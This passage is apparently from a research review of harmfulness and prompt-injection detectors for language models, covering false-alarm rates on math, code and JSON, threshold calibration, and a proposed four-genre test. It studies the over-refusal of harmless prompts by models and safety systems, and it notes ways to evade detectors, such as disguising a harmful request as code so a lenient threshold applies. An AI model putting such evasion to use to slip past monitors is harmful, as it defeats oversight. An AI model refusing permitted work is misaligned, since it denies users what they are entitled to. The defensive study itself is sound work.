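Here z̄ₜ is the average score of the window ending at token t, and τ is a constant, set to 1. Suppose a harmless program has 999 windows that score −4 and one that scores 3. The high-scoring window gets about 52% of the weight, instead of the 0.1% it would get in a plain average, so training concentrates on the window that would cause a false alarm. In use, the probe replaces the window with a moving average, which stores only one number between tokens.

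The full two-stage system marked 0.05% of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for refusal. Some of those exchanges may have been harmful, so the system wrongly marked at most about one harmless exchange in 2,000. This limit doesn't apply to the probe alone, which flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's system refused 0.38% of traffic, so 0.05% is a large improvement. But the probe may not be the reason, because two other designs in the same paper refused only 0.036% and 0.038% of production traffic without a probe. The probe's clearer benefit was reducing computation. The final system needed about an eighth as much as the more efficient of those two designs.

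He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, adapted this method for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content. They found that a few high-scoring tokens could still decide the result, so that a harmless conversation which named a dangerous pathogen might set off an alarm. During training, their probe averages the K highest-scoring windows, with K = 8:

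S = (1/K) × (sum of the K highest values of z̄ₜ)

They also penalise large differences among the scores of suspicious windows in harmless examples, which discourages isolated spikes. They don't apply this penalty to harmful examples, because real evidence of harm may be scattered through a conversation.

At a 1% false-positive rate, the method improved the true-positive rate by 35.55% over earlier streaming probes, which score text as the model processes it. He and colleagues probably mean percentage points, because they also report a 16.80% gain in log-space AUROC, which is the difference between 65.35% and 82.15%. Log-space AUROC is a version of AUROC that focuses on false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

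The result means the probe catches more attacks at the same false-positive rate. It doesn't show that one threshold works for every kind of input, because each test had its own threshold, set to flag 1% of that test's harmless examples.

Averaging eight windows also gives limited protection against a single spike. A new window starts at every token, so the spike falls within 16 overlapping windows, which can make up all of the top eight. Even so, the averaging rule alone raised the log-space AUROC from 65.35% to 78.83% on biology tests with Llama, and the penalty accounted for the rest of the gain. The rule may help mainly through its effect on training.

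Long harmless conversations full of technical terms remained difficult to classify. In one example, most probes flagged a request for advice on *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease. Suppressing isolated spikes doesn't help when the score stays high throughout a passage, as it might in a long table of chemical names.

### Measured rates on code and other formats

None of these studies compares harmless prose, code, logs and tables at a single threshold. Kramár and colleagues report rates for code, because all of the roughly 33,000 harmless short prompts in their test were coding requests. But they used the non-coding prompts to choose the thresholds, so they have no matching test result for chat. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues don't divide production traffic by format.

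He and colleagues report separate results for several harmless datasets, but none consists of code. On Llama 3.1 8B, their probe's log-space AUROC was 99.9% when the harmless examples were MMLU science questions, 68.0% when they were ordinary chats about chemistry, and 62.3% when they were molecule-generation tasks, of which there were only 50. Another test used 448 harmless prompts containing biological keywords. Some had the keyword in a code comment, but the published results combine these with crossword clues, translations and other contexts.

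Alfano and colleagues made the most direct measurement on code, testing their probe on 3,217 harmless coding sessions of up to 1.02 million tokens. With thresholds meant to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, their probe flagged 0.56% of the coding sessions, while a probe with attention-weighted pooling flagged 1.62%. At the same thresholds, their probe flagged 5.7% of 750 harmless cybersecurity requests, so a security topic seems to raise its risk of a false alarm much more than code does. The coding sessions mix conversation with code and tool output, so we can't tell from the 0.56% how the probe treats any one format, such as the JSON that tools often return.

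## Detectors that pass math and code, and where structured text still fails

Models running CAST got every math question wrong, but several other activation-based detectors raise no false alarms on math or code. These include MLPM, the two-centre detector described earlier, as well as HERALD and ReFuse. The last two share some of CAST's ingredients, which helps narrow down what could have gone wrong with CAST.

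### HERALD follows a cosine through the layers

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* introduces HERALD, which its developers trained on WildGuardMix, the same collection behind MLPM. HERALD has a separate harm direction for each layer, which it finds by linear discriminant analysis (LDA):

v = S⁻¹(μ_harmful − μ_harmless)

Here S measures how much prompts with the same label vary at that layer. LDA gives less weight to axes with more variation, as the two-centre score described earlier does. In a made-up example, each activation has two numbers, one reflecting writing style (variance 100) and one reflecting harm (variance 1), and the group means differ by (5, 1). The difference of means points mostly along style. LDA divides each number in that difference by the matching variance, which gives (0.05, 1), a direction almost entirely along harm.

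When a new prompt arrives, HERALD computes the cosine between the last token's activation and the harm direction at every layer. Unlike CAST's score, this cosine keeps its sign. Two invented prompts in a five-layer model might look like this:

| Prompt | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Harmless | −0.03 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

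HERALD summarises each row in seven numbers, including the last value, the total rise, the share of steps at which the cosine rises, and the first layer at which it passes a preset level. The harmful prompt's cosine rises at all four steps, by 0.43 in total, while the harmless prompt's rises at two of the four, by 0.05 in total. A neural network with 288 parameters turns the seven numbers into a probability, and HERALD flags the prompt if that probability is at least 0.5. On Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine rises at 83% of steps for real jailbreaks and 49% for harmless prompts.

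The table shows the share of harmless prompts that HERALD flagged. Codex contains programming prompts, and TruthfulQA contains questions that people often answer wrongly.

| Model | GSM8K | Codex | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 2.2% | 5.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 2.7% | 6.1% |
| OLMo2 7B | 0% | 0% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 2.1% | 4.6% |

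Cosine similarity alone therefore can't explain CAST's failure. The two detectors may treat a cosine near zero differently. If a math problem's activations were at right angles to the harm direction at every layer, its row would resemble the harmless one above and HERALD would pass it. A CAST rule that fires below its threshold would refuse the same problem. But the average cosines in the paper come from WildGuardMix prompts, so it isn't known whether math problems score near zero or well below zero on HERALD's directions.

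Everyday instructions cause more false alarms than math. One possible reason, which nobody has tested, is that harmful requests are also mostly written in ordinary language, so Alpaca's instructions resemble them more than a word problem or a Python function does.

The paper's text and tables don't always agree. For example, the text reports a lead of 2.5 to 3 points over other safety classifiers on one set of jailbreaks, but the table shows 0.9 points. The zeros for math and code would be more convincing if another team had reproduced them, although MLPM's similar results make them plausible.

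### ReFuse reads a reply before it exists

Most language models write one token at a time. A diffusion language model starts with a reply of only blank "mask" tokens and fills them in over many steps, working on several positions at once. The model computes activations for the blank positions before it has written anything, and a detector can read both these and the prompt's activations.

Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, built a detector called ReFuse on this idea. One linear probe reads the average of the prompt's last-layer activations, and another reads the average over the 256 blank positions of the reply. Each gives a probability of harm, and ReFuse refuses the request if a weighted average of the two reaches a threshold:

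λp_prompt + (1 − λ)p_reply ≥ τ

Hazimeh and colleagues used 2,048 prompts to develop the probes. Half were harmful requests from WildJailbreak. The other half were harmless and came equally from Alpaca and WildJailbreak, with some of the WildJailbreak ones resembling harmful requests. None of the prompts came from a dedicated math or code set.

To choose λ and τ, they tried many combinations on a tenth of these prompts, which would include only about 100 harmless ones. They kept the combinations that no other beat on both missed attacks and false alarms, then picked the "knee", the point on the trade-off curve farthest from a straight line between its ends.

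The table shows the number of refusals out of 180 prompts per set on LLaDA 8B, a diffusion model. ARC-Challenge contains multiple-choice science questions from school exams. The one-pass variant saves computation by reading the prompt's activations with the blank reply already attached.

| Detector | MATH-500 | MBPP (code) | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt probe alone | 0 | 0 | 2 |
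| Reply probe alone | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ReFuse | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Prompt probe alone, one-pass | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| ReFuse, one-pass | 5 | 0 | 20 |

ReFuse refused no math or code prompts, though with only 180 prompts per set, a true refusal rate of about 1% could easily go unnoticed. The results were similar on two other diffusion models. On one of them, Dream 7B, ReFuse refused four MATH-500 prompts, but the undefended model also refused four, so the detector probably caused none of the refusals.

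The one-pass variant refused 2.78% of MATH-500 and 11.11% of ARC-Challenge (20 questions). Used alone, neither of its probes refused any math, and they refused at most three science questions between them. The variant probably refused more because its threshold was lower. Its score is a weighted average of the two probes' probabilities, so if both are below 0.5, the score is too. Assuming each probe alone uses the usual cut-off of 0.5, the variant could refuse 20 science questions only with a lower threshold. With a threshold of 0.25, for example, it would refuse a question that scored 0.35 on one probe and 0.30 on the other, although neither probe alone would flag it.

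The type of classifier also mattered. Hazimeh and colleagues replaced ReFuse's linear probes with small neural networks or transformers and chose new thresholds. The average refusal rate on the three harmless sets rose from 0.74% to 2.59% with the neural networks and 3.70% with the transformers. Fewer attacks succeeded, so these classifiers may have been stricter overall rather than worse at recognising harmless prompts.

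### How the designs differ from CAST

The CAST column combines the original recipe with the results from AlphaSteer's comparison, whose developers did not publish every setting they used.

| | CAST | HERALD | ReFuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training contrast | Harmful prompts against Alpaca | Harmful against harmless prompts in WildGuardMix | Harmful WildJailbreak prompts against Alpaca and harmless WildJailbreak prompts |
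| Score | Absolute cosine at one layer | Seven features of signed cosines at all layers | Weighted average of two linear probes' probabilities |
| Fires when the score is | Below the threshold on Llama, above it in some other rules | At or above the threshold | At or above the threshold |
| Choice of threshold | Search for the best F1 on training prompts | Fixed at 0.5 | Knee of the trade-off on validation prompts |
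| Math and code | No correct answers on GSM8K or MATH-500 | No flags on GSM8K or Codex | No refusals on MATH-500 or MBPP with LLaDA |

CAST and HERALD both ran on Llama 3.1 8B with questions from GSM8K, so the choice of model can't explain the whole contrast. HERALD's result is based on counting flags, while CAST's depends on the damage that steering does after a flag. But in the plot of CAST's scores on Llama, most math prompts fell on the side that triggers refusal, so the detectors themselves must have behaved differently.

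The most specific explanation is that CAST's rule on Llama flags inputs as harmful when they lack similarity to the condition vector, whereas HERALD and ReFuse fire only on a positive sign of harm.

ReFuse's scores suggest that being unlike harmful prompts is not the only reason harmless prompts pass. Its probes first standardise each number in the activation, so an average training prompt should score near 0.5. Yet 90% of 698 harmless test prompts that the model answered scored 0.0009 or less on the reply probe. A score that low requires a value of about −7 before the sigmoid, which puts these prompts far on the harmless side. The group mixes several kinds of prompt, and Hazimeh and colleagues don't give separate scores for math and code.

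The harmless training prompts could also matter. Unlike Alpaca, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak contain harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, which makes it harder for a detector to rely on style alone. A dedicated math set seems unnecessary, since ReFuse had none and AlphaSteer kept its math accuracy after its developers removed math from its fitting data.

Another difference is that CAST finds its direction by PCA, without using the labels, while the other two use them. When HERALD's developers replaced LDA with a form of PCA, average F1 on harmful-prompt benchmarks fell by only 0.9 to 1.2 points. This is only weak evidence that PCA is a minor factor, because they used it differently from CAST and didn't report how the change affected results on math.

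No study has started from CAST and changed these features one at a time while measuring false alarms on math or code. Chrabąszcz and colleagues come closest, because they trained MLPM and two simpler detectors on the same prompts. They ran the simpler detectors on four models, and in seven of the eight combinations these flagged at most 0.6% of GSM8K. The exception was the 15.7% on OLMo2 mentioned earlier. The simpler detectors also flagged at most one of the 164 coding prompts. A detector therefore doesn't need HERALD's path through the layers, or even more than one layer, to pass math.

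They also used MLPM to decide when to steer a model towards refusal. Llama refused 53.8% of WildGuardMix's harmless prompts when they steered it on every prompt, and 4.7% when they steered it only on prompts that MLPM flagged. However, with this selective steering, Llama gave harmful answers to 44.6% of harmful prompts, compared with 36.2% with no defence, so the steering itself worked poorly. The published results for MLPM with steering don't include math. Testing MLPM with CAST's refusal vector on GSM8K would show whether replacing the detector is enough to prevent the failure.

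### Puzzles and exam questions

A detector that passes math and code can still misfire on other formal tasks. Chrabąszcz and colleagues also tested 1,080 prompts from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 types of task chosen because language models found them difficult. On Mistral 7B, one of the simpler detectors flagged 29.4% of these prompts but only one of the 1,319 GSM8K problems. MLPM flagged nothing in either set on the same model. On the base version of Mistral, it flagged 11.8% of the BIG-Bench Hard prompts but no GSM8K problems.

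Some of the other large errors also involve exam-style questions. The one-pass version of ReFuse refused far more ARC-Challenge questions than math problems, and MLPM flagged about half of MMLU on one reasoning model. Both sets are multiple choice, so lists of lettered options might raise the detectors' scores. But the detectors, models and subjects all differ, and HERALD flagged less than 1% of MMLU despite the same format. Running a detector on the same questions with and without their answer options could test the idea.

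### Text classifiers that flag JSON

The most detailed measurements on structured text come from detectors for prompt injections, the planted instructions described earlier. AI agents constantly read the outputs of software tools, such as calendar entries or order records. These are often in JSON or YAML, which label each piece of data with a key.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, collected tool outputs from two agent benchmarks by running the tool calls that solve each task. Liu did this without using a language model or any attack, so every output was harmless. AgentDojo supplied 339 outputs in YAML, and τ-bench supplied 1,533 in JSON. Liu then ran fifteen detectors, at their default thresholds, on these outputs. The table shows the share of harmless text that some of these detectors flagged. "Ordinary text" combines web pages, business emails and README files.

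| Detector | Ordinary text | AgentDojo (YAML) | τ-bench (JSON) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 66.9% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 11.0% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 5.8% | 31.9% | 4.8% |
| Prismor | 57.7% | 6.5% | 46.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages, so a developer who tested it only on those would not have learned that it misfires on JSON. A system that stopped whenever ProtectAI v2 flagged an output would interrupt 80.3% of τ-bench's harmless tasks. PIGuard gave the maximum score of 1.00 to a tool output that only confirmed a password change.

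All fifteen detectors take text as input. Most are small language models fine-tuned as classifiers, and each processes the tool output with its own weights. Liu also gave two larger general-purpose models the user's request and the tool output, and asked whether the output was meant to make the agent do something else. A text classifier computes its own activations, but none of the seventeen systems uses the activations of the agent it protects.

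These results show that a detector can misfire on JSON without reading an agent's activations. So when an activation-based detector wrongly flags structured text, its use of activations isn't necessarily the cause. A text classifier trained on the same examples might make the same mistake. But the results don't rule out activations as a cause, because Liu didn't test an activation-based detector on the same outputs.

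The YAML and JSON benchmarks also differ in subject and tools, so format alone doesn't explain the difference between their columns. Liu tested format more directly by removing the YAML keys from AgentDojo outputs and keeping only the values. PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it caught about as many attacks as before. In a similar test on README files, removing links, tables and other markup cut its false-positive rate from 24.6% to 5.6%. Removing keys also removes words and shortens the text, but these tests are better evidence about format than a comparison of two benchmarks.

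Labeling the source of a text can affect a detector's output as much as the text's format does. Another detector, Sheltron, accepts a special token that indicates where the text came from. It flagged 85.6% of τ-bench's harmless outputs when the token was "other", and 4.4% when the token marked the text as a tool result.

Horizon-Labs's training data included attacks planted in documents and tool outputs, which may help explain its low rates. Such training doesn't seem essential, though, because Prompt Guard 2 also flagged almost nothing, and its published description mentions no agent data.

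### Probes on tool outputs

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, trained linear probes on the activations of six open models running AgentDojo tasks. The probes read the activation at the last token before the model replies and estimate whether the latest tool output contains an injection.

In the standard training data, every example comes from a conversation that contains an attack. The positive examples are the moments just after the agent reads the injection, and the negative examples are all other moments in the same conversations. Injections tend to arrive at predictable points and make the tool output longer. Kale and Vishwanath found that a classifier with only seven position and length features, and no access to the model, reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98.

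They then tested the probes on three kinds of harmless case. A "clean twin" is the same moment in the same task without the injection. A "look-alike" is a harmless notice formatted like an attack. A "harmless instruction" asks a person, not the agent, to do something ordinary, like taking their laptop to a workshop. The table gives the median share of each kind flagged across the six models at the default threshold, on new tasks in applications from the probes' training data.

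| Probe | Clean twins | Look-alikes | Harmless instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 80% | 98% | 90% |
| Logistic regression, standard data | 59% | 95% | 81% |
| Logistic regression, with matched harmless examples | 17% | 11% | 33% |

The last two rows use the same type of classifier, so the improvement between them comes from the training data. The matched examples that Kale and Vishwanath added included clean twins and look-alikes but no harmless instructions, so the lower rate on harmless instructions shows some benefit beyond the kinds of text they added.

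Position and length are the more likely cause of these false alarms, and YAML has little to do with them. The standard training data already included ordinary tool outputs as negative examples, so the format alone didn't mark a prompt as an attack. A developer who saw a probe flag 80% of harmless tool outputs might still blame the format. Kale and Vishwanath could distinguish these causes because each clean twin kept the conversation the same and removed only the attack.

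In applications absent from the probes' training data, training on the matched examples cut the median share of clean twins flagged from 39% to 6%, but it also lowered the share of plain-text attacks caught at the default threshold from 89% to 58%. The same examples also improved a text-only filter, which again suggests that some of these errors come from the training examples and not from the use of activations.

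## Setting and testing a threshold across kinds of input

A detector can rank harmful prompts above harmless ones and still flag nearly every math problem if its threshold is too low for math. Developers usually set the threshold from the scores of harmless prompts, so their choice of prompts affects which inputs the detector flags.

### Where the promised rate comes from

To aim for a false-positive rate α, developers score a calibration set C of harmless prompts and place the threshold so that a share α of the scores lie above it:

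τ = Q₁₋α({s(x) : x ∈ C})

Here Q₁₋α is the (1 − α) quantile of the scores, so a fraction 1 − α of them are at or below it. With 200 prompts and a target of 5%, the threshold is just below the tenth-highest score.

If a new harmless prompt comes from the same source as the calibration set, its score is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking, so it has about a 5% chance of landing above the threshold. This holds for any scoring method, even a random one, but only if the new prompt resembles the calibration prompts. In a genre whose scores run higher, more harmless prompts land above the threshold. In the earlier example, an offset of two standard deviations raised the rate from 5% to 64%.

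Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, tested thresholds set on a different kind of input and on the same kind. They first set a threshold to flag 5% of the harmless half of a prompt-injection dataset and applied it to XSTest's safe prompts. A difference-of-means probe flagged 27% of them, and one carried over from a different model flagged 31%. When they set the threshold on half of XSTest's safe prompts and tested on the other half, the rate was near 5%.

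Every detector calibrated this way came close to the 5% target rate, but the share of harmful prompts caught ranged from 86% for the difference-of-means probe to 6% for the weakest method, so hitting the target isn't evidence that a detector works.

The false-positive rate also varies by chance. With 200 calibration prompts and a 5% target, the true rate will fall between roughly 3% and 8% nine times in ten. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), thresholds set on 100 harmless prompts for a 5% target gave rates of 4% to 9% on other harmless prompts. A calibration set that small could produce this spread by chance.

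### From curated prompts to real users

Tehabsim and colleagues tested whether thresholds set on tidy instructions still work on real traffic. Besides MTK and a linear probe, they tested HiddenDetect, which detects refusal-related patterns in hidden states, and GradSafe, which uses gradients (how the model's error would change with its weights). Their baseline was perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. They set each threshold on 200 curated Dolly prompts, aiming to flag 5% of harmless prompts. The table shows how many harmless prompts each detector flagged in ToxicChat, a collection of messages from real chatbot users.

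| Model | MTK | Linear probe | GradSafe | HiddenDetect | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 23.6% | 19.8% | 7.8% | 7.8% | 16.2% |
| Llama-3 8B | 11.6% | 12.4% | 11.0% | 6.8% | 12.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 27.2% | 16.6% | 30.4% | 2.6% | 13.8% |
| Vicuna 7B | 25.2% | 16.4% | 26.0% | 9.8% | 17.4% |

Chance variation in the sample of 200 prompts could explain rates up to about 9%, but 16 of the 20 rates are higher. HiddenDetect stayed closest to the target, but on Mistral it caught only 3.7% of attacks at the same threshold.

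Part of the cause is that MTK and the linear probe both used other Dolly prompts as harmless examples. Dolly prompts therefore scored unusually low, which pulled the threshold down. Developers who calibrate on the same dataset they trained on will also set the threshold too low without noticing. This overlap can't be the whole cause, though, because perplexity uses no harmless examples and its rate still rose to between 12% and 17%.

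When Tehabsim and colleagues set the thresholds on ToxicChat instead, MTK's rate on other ToxicChat prompts fell to between 3.2% and 5.4%. But the stricter thresholds let more attacks through. The linear probe's average detection rate across 12 types of attack fell from 95% to 71% on Llama-2, and from 77% to 40% on Vicuna. With a 1% target, no detector that used the model's internals caught more than 42% of attacks on average.

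A small change in the threshold can also greatly change how often a detector catches one type of attack. As MTK's false-positive rate on Llama-2 rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, its detection rate for SAA went from 11% to 100%. Reporting results at several thresholds, rather than one, would reveal such a jump.

These results show that a threshold can fail when harmless chat changes in style. Switching to source code is probably a larger change, but the test included no math or code, so the size and even the direction of the error on those inputs are unknown.

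### Which harmless prompts set the threshold

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, chose thresholds differently. They counted how many harmless test prompts each of 15 models refused without any detector, then set each detector's threshold to flag exactly that many, so that a detector couldn't outperform the model's own refusals just by flagging more prompts.

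Their harmless prompts came in two kinds. Some were ordinary Alpaca instructions in which one or two words now sounded violent, such as a request to "assassinate procrastination". The others put a harmless request inside the elaborate framing typical of jailbreaks. The choice between them changed the outcome for a linear probe trained on 2,000 examples of each label:

| Harmless prompts behind the threshold | Harmful prompts caught, compared with the model's own refusals |
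|---|---|
| Both kinds | 2 points fewer |
| Jailbreak-style only | 8 points fewer |
| Alarming words only | 47 points more |

Despite the apparent success in the last row, the probe flagged 59% of the harmless jailbreak-style prompts at that threshold, whereas the models themselves refused about 4% of them. The probe's training data contained many harmless requests with alarming words, which probably taught it to score such requests low. A low threshold was then enough to let them pass, but most of the harmless jailbreak-style prompts scored above it, so the false alarms shifted to those prompts.

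Setting the threshold on ordinary harmless requests worked no better. The probe then flagged 35% of the two unusual kinds of input combined. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier that takes only text as input, flagged 37%, so this failure isn't limited to detectors that use another model's activations.

Setting a threshold on harmful prompts doesn't avoid the problem. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest and chose thresholds that caught 90% of its harmful prompts. On OR-Bench, another set of harmful and harmless requests, the same thresholds caught only 19% to 34% of the harmful ones. At their default threshold, the probes wrongly flagged 0% to 3% of Alpaca prompts and 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming requests. None of these tests involved equations or programs.

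### How many prompts a test needs

A detector that flags none of n harmless prompts may still have a false-positive rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no flags is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Harmless prompts tested, none flagged | 95% upper limit on the false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
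| 180 | 1.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,319 | 0.2% |

ReFuse had no false alarms on 180 math prompts and 180 code prompts, which rules out a false-alarm rate of 5% on each but not one of 1.5%. MLPM had none on 1,319 GSM8K problems, which is much stronger evidence of a low rate. Even a 1% limit allows up to 10,000 false alarms per million requests.

These limits assume that the prompts are independent. If a developer makes 300 test prompts by putting different numbers into 20 templates, they may provide little more evidence than 20 independent prompts would.

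The same arithmetic sets a minimum size for a calibration set. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, asked how many independent harmless cases developers need before they can be 95% confident that the true rate is at most α. The answer is:

m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α)

The minimum number of harmless cases is 29 for a 10% limit on false alarms, 59 for a 5% limit and 299 for a 1% limit. With only that many cases, developers must set the threshold at the highest harmless score, which may be so high that the detector misses most attacks. One of Gao's tests had only 23 harmless cases for calibration, so the procedure set no threshold. The detector therefore raised no alarms, which Gao counts as a missing result instead of a perfect score.

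Even a large enough calibration set does not protect against a change in the inputs. In another test, on AI agents facing prompt injections, Gao used 100 harmless cases to set thresholds for a false-positive rate of at most 10%. On new cases, the rate was 18.7% for a probe and 20.0% for a combination of the probe with text-based predictions. If the new cases had come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, the chance of a rate at least as high as the probe's would have been about 0.2%.

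An overall false-positive rate can also hide a higher rate in one group. At a stricter threshold, a text-based monitor in the same test had a false-positive rate of 2.7% overall and 14.3% on tasks involving Slack, a workplace messaging service. Those figures come from only two false alarms, both on Slack tasks, so they illustrate the risk but don't measure it well.

Comparing two genres takes more prompts than checking one. A developer needs about 435 independent prompts in each genre to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 5% and 10%. Writing the same requests in both genres usually reduces that number, because differences between requests then largely cancel.

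### One request in four genres

Existing benchmarks can't show whether a detector responds to a genre's form, because GSM8K differs from Alpaca in topic, length and phrasing as well. The test described here is a proposal, and no known study has run it on a harmfulness detector. It writes each request in four genres and keeps the content the same. The baker problem could become:

| Genre | Version |
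|---|---|
| Prose | A baker sells 12 loaves an hour. How many does she sell in 7 hours? |
| Code | `loaves_per_hour = 12; hours = 7  # how many loaves does the baker sell?` |
| JSON | `{"seller": "baker", "loaves_per_hour": 12, "hours": 7, "find": "loaves sold"}` |
| LaTeX | `A baker sells $r = 12$ loaves an hour. Find $rt$ for $t = 7$ hours.` |

The test set also needs harmful requests in every genre. A request for a phishing email could appear as a comment above an unfinished function or as the value of a "task" key. Without such cases, a detector that never fires on code would get a perfect score on code. Kramár and colleagues' mean probe came close to never firing on long prompts.

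A simple check, which Mishra and colleagues used, is to add the share of harmful prompts a detector misses to the share of harmless ones it flags. A detector that ignores the content gets a sum of about 1, however strict its threshold. On jailbreak-style prompts, a published detector called Latent Guard missed 80% of harmful prompts and flagged 3% of harmless ones on Qwen3 32B, for a sum of 0.83. On Gemma 3 12B it missed 11% and flagged 79%, for a sum of 0.90. Its performance was close to guessing on both models, although its false positive rate alone makes it look far better on Qwen3 32B.

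For each genre, the test should report the false-positive and true-positive rates at one shared threshold. It should also report the AUROC for harmful against harmless prompts within that genre, so that readers don't mistake a shift in the genre's scores for a failure to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones.

Automatic rewriting may change more than the format. Mishra and colleagues used one language model to insert alarming words and a second to confirm that the request was unchanged and still harmless. They read ten of the pairs that passed this check and found about two weak, so a person should also review a sample. These rewrites, like Wang and colleagues' paraphrases, changed the wording but not the genre, so a rewriter would need new instructions for JSON or LaTeX.

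Liu's removal of YAML keys and markup is the closest test of format itself, but it helped less at strict thresholds. With the keys removed and the false-positive rate set at 1%, PIGuard caught only 3.0% of attacks and ProtectAI v2 caught 13.2%. *SelfGuard* (2026), which detects jailbreaks that combine text and images, is a precedent for reporting false positives separately for each cue. Its evaluation uses three harmless sets of 218 samples, each imitating one sign of an attack. The set with alarming wording had the highest false-positive rate, at 18.35%, ahead of the sets with manipulated formatting and with mismatches between image and text.

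A converted word problem isn't much like a real program, so developers should add samples from real repositories, configuration files and papers. Converted requests can show whether format changes the score, but developers need the real samples to estimate how often this causes errors in use.

### Telling the explanations apart

The next step is to retrain the detector with one genre left out of its training data, then, as a separate test, to set its threshold with that genre left out of the calibration set. This extends Fomin's method of holding out whole datasets. Keeping the two tests separate distinguishes errors in what the detector learned from errors in where the threshold lies. All versions of a request must stay together in either the training or the test data, because otherwise the detector could recognise the request itself. With linear probes, each retraining takes minutes once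 the activations are available.

The three candidate explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | False positives when training omits the genre | AUROC within the genre when training omits it | Effect of a threshold set on the genre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift: the detector hasn't learned to recognise harm in this genre | Higher or lower | Falls | Restores the false-positive rate but misses more harm |
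| Surface feature: training data link the genre's form to harm | Lower | Stays the same or rises | Restores the rate for that genre, but the link remains |
| Geometry: an offset raises every score in the genre | Stay high | Stays as high as in prose | Restores both error rates |

If a detector misfires on a genre because of a surface feature, removing the genre's harmful prompts from the training data should reduce false alarms, even though the genre becomes less familiar. This prediction applies only if the original data contain the genre mainly in harmful prompts. Developers can also check whether an offset in the genre's scores comes from sampling error by retraining on different random samples. If it does, the scores should rise in some versions of the detector and fall in others.

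Suppose a detector flags 5% of harmless prose and catches 91% of harmful prose, but flags 64% of harmless JSON at the same threshold. Whether a higher threshold for JSON would fix this depends on how well the detector separates harmful JSON from harmless JSON. If it catches nearly all harmful JSON and the AUROC within JSON matches that for prose, the likely cause is an offset, and a higher threshold would restore the 5% and 91% rates. If it catches only 67% of harmful JSON, the AUROC is about 0.52, and raising the threshold until it flags 5% of harmless JSON would leave it catching about 6% of harmful JSON.

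If a detector flags the same requests in all four versions, their topic or vocabulary explains the flags better than their format does. If a classifier that uses only word counts makes the same mistakes after training on the same prompts, the activations probably aren't the cause.

Developers should also record which harmless prompts the model refuses with the detector switched off. Mishra and colleagues found that detectors that read the last formatting token before the reply largely tracked whether each model would refuse. For example, Gemma 3 12B refused to list synonyms for "happy" that a user could "murder" in an essay, and Latent Guard flagged the prompt when it read that token. Llama 3 8B answered the same prompt, and Latent Guard did not flag it. A detector like this could flag a harmless LaTeX problem because the model was about to refuse it.

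### What each remedy costs

If the AUROC within a genre is low, the detector needs better training data. If the AUROC is high but the false-positive rate is wrong, a new threshold may be enough. This rule is also a proposal, because the available tests cover each remedy separately and mostly on other kinds of input.

Adding math and code to the training data is the most direct way to improve the ranking. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues tested a similar step on probes for "high-stakes" conversations, in which a wrong answer could do real damage. Adding 32 labelled examples from the kind of data they wanted to monitor raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97. Most developers could collect a few hundred examples per genre.

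If developers add only harmless code to a probe's training data, the probe can learn to treat code as safe. It would then miss harmful code instead of flagging harmless code, and attackers could easily evade it by writing their requests as code. Harmful code is harder to collect than harmless code. Training on one genre also may not help with another, so developers who add Python and LaTeX still have to test JSON.

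Calibration needs no harmful examples, so it takes less work. The table extends the earlier invented example, in which code scores two standard deviations higher than chat. In the mixed set, 10% of the prompts are code.

| Threshold set on | Harmless chat flagged | Harmless code flagged | Harmful chat caught | Harmful code caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 5% | 64% | 91% | nearly 100% |
| A mix of chat and code | 1.2% | 39% | 77% | nearly 100% |
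| Code | 0.01% | 5% | 26% | 91% |
| Each genre separately | 5% | 5% | 91% | 91% |

With the mixed set, the false-alarm rate averages 5%, but most false alarms still come from code, and the detector misses more harmful chat than before. A mixed set is therefore a reasonable choice only when genres get similar scores.

Separate thresholds do best in the table, provided the system always identifies the genre correctly. An attacker could add a few lines of code to a harmful chat request so that the system applies the lenient code threshold. If such requests still score like chat, the detector would catch 26% of them instead of 91%. The system could also apply the wrong threshold to ordinary inputs that mix genres, such as a question followed by a program.

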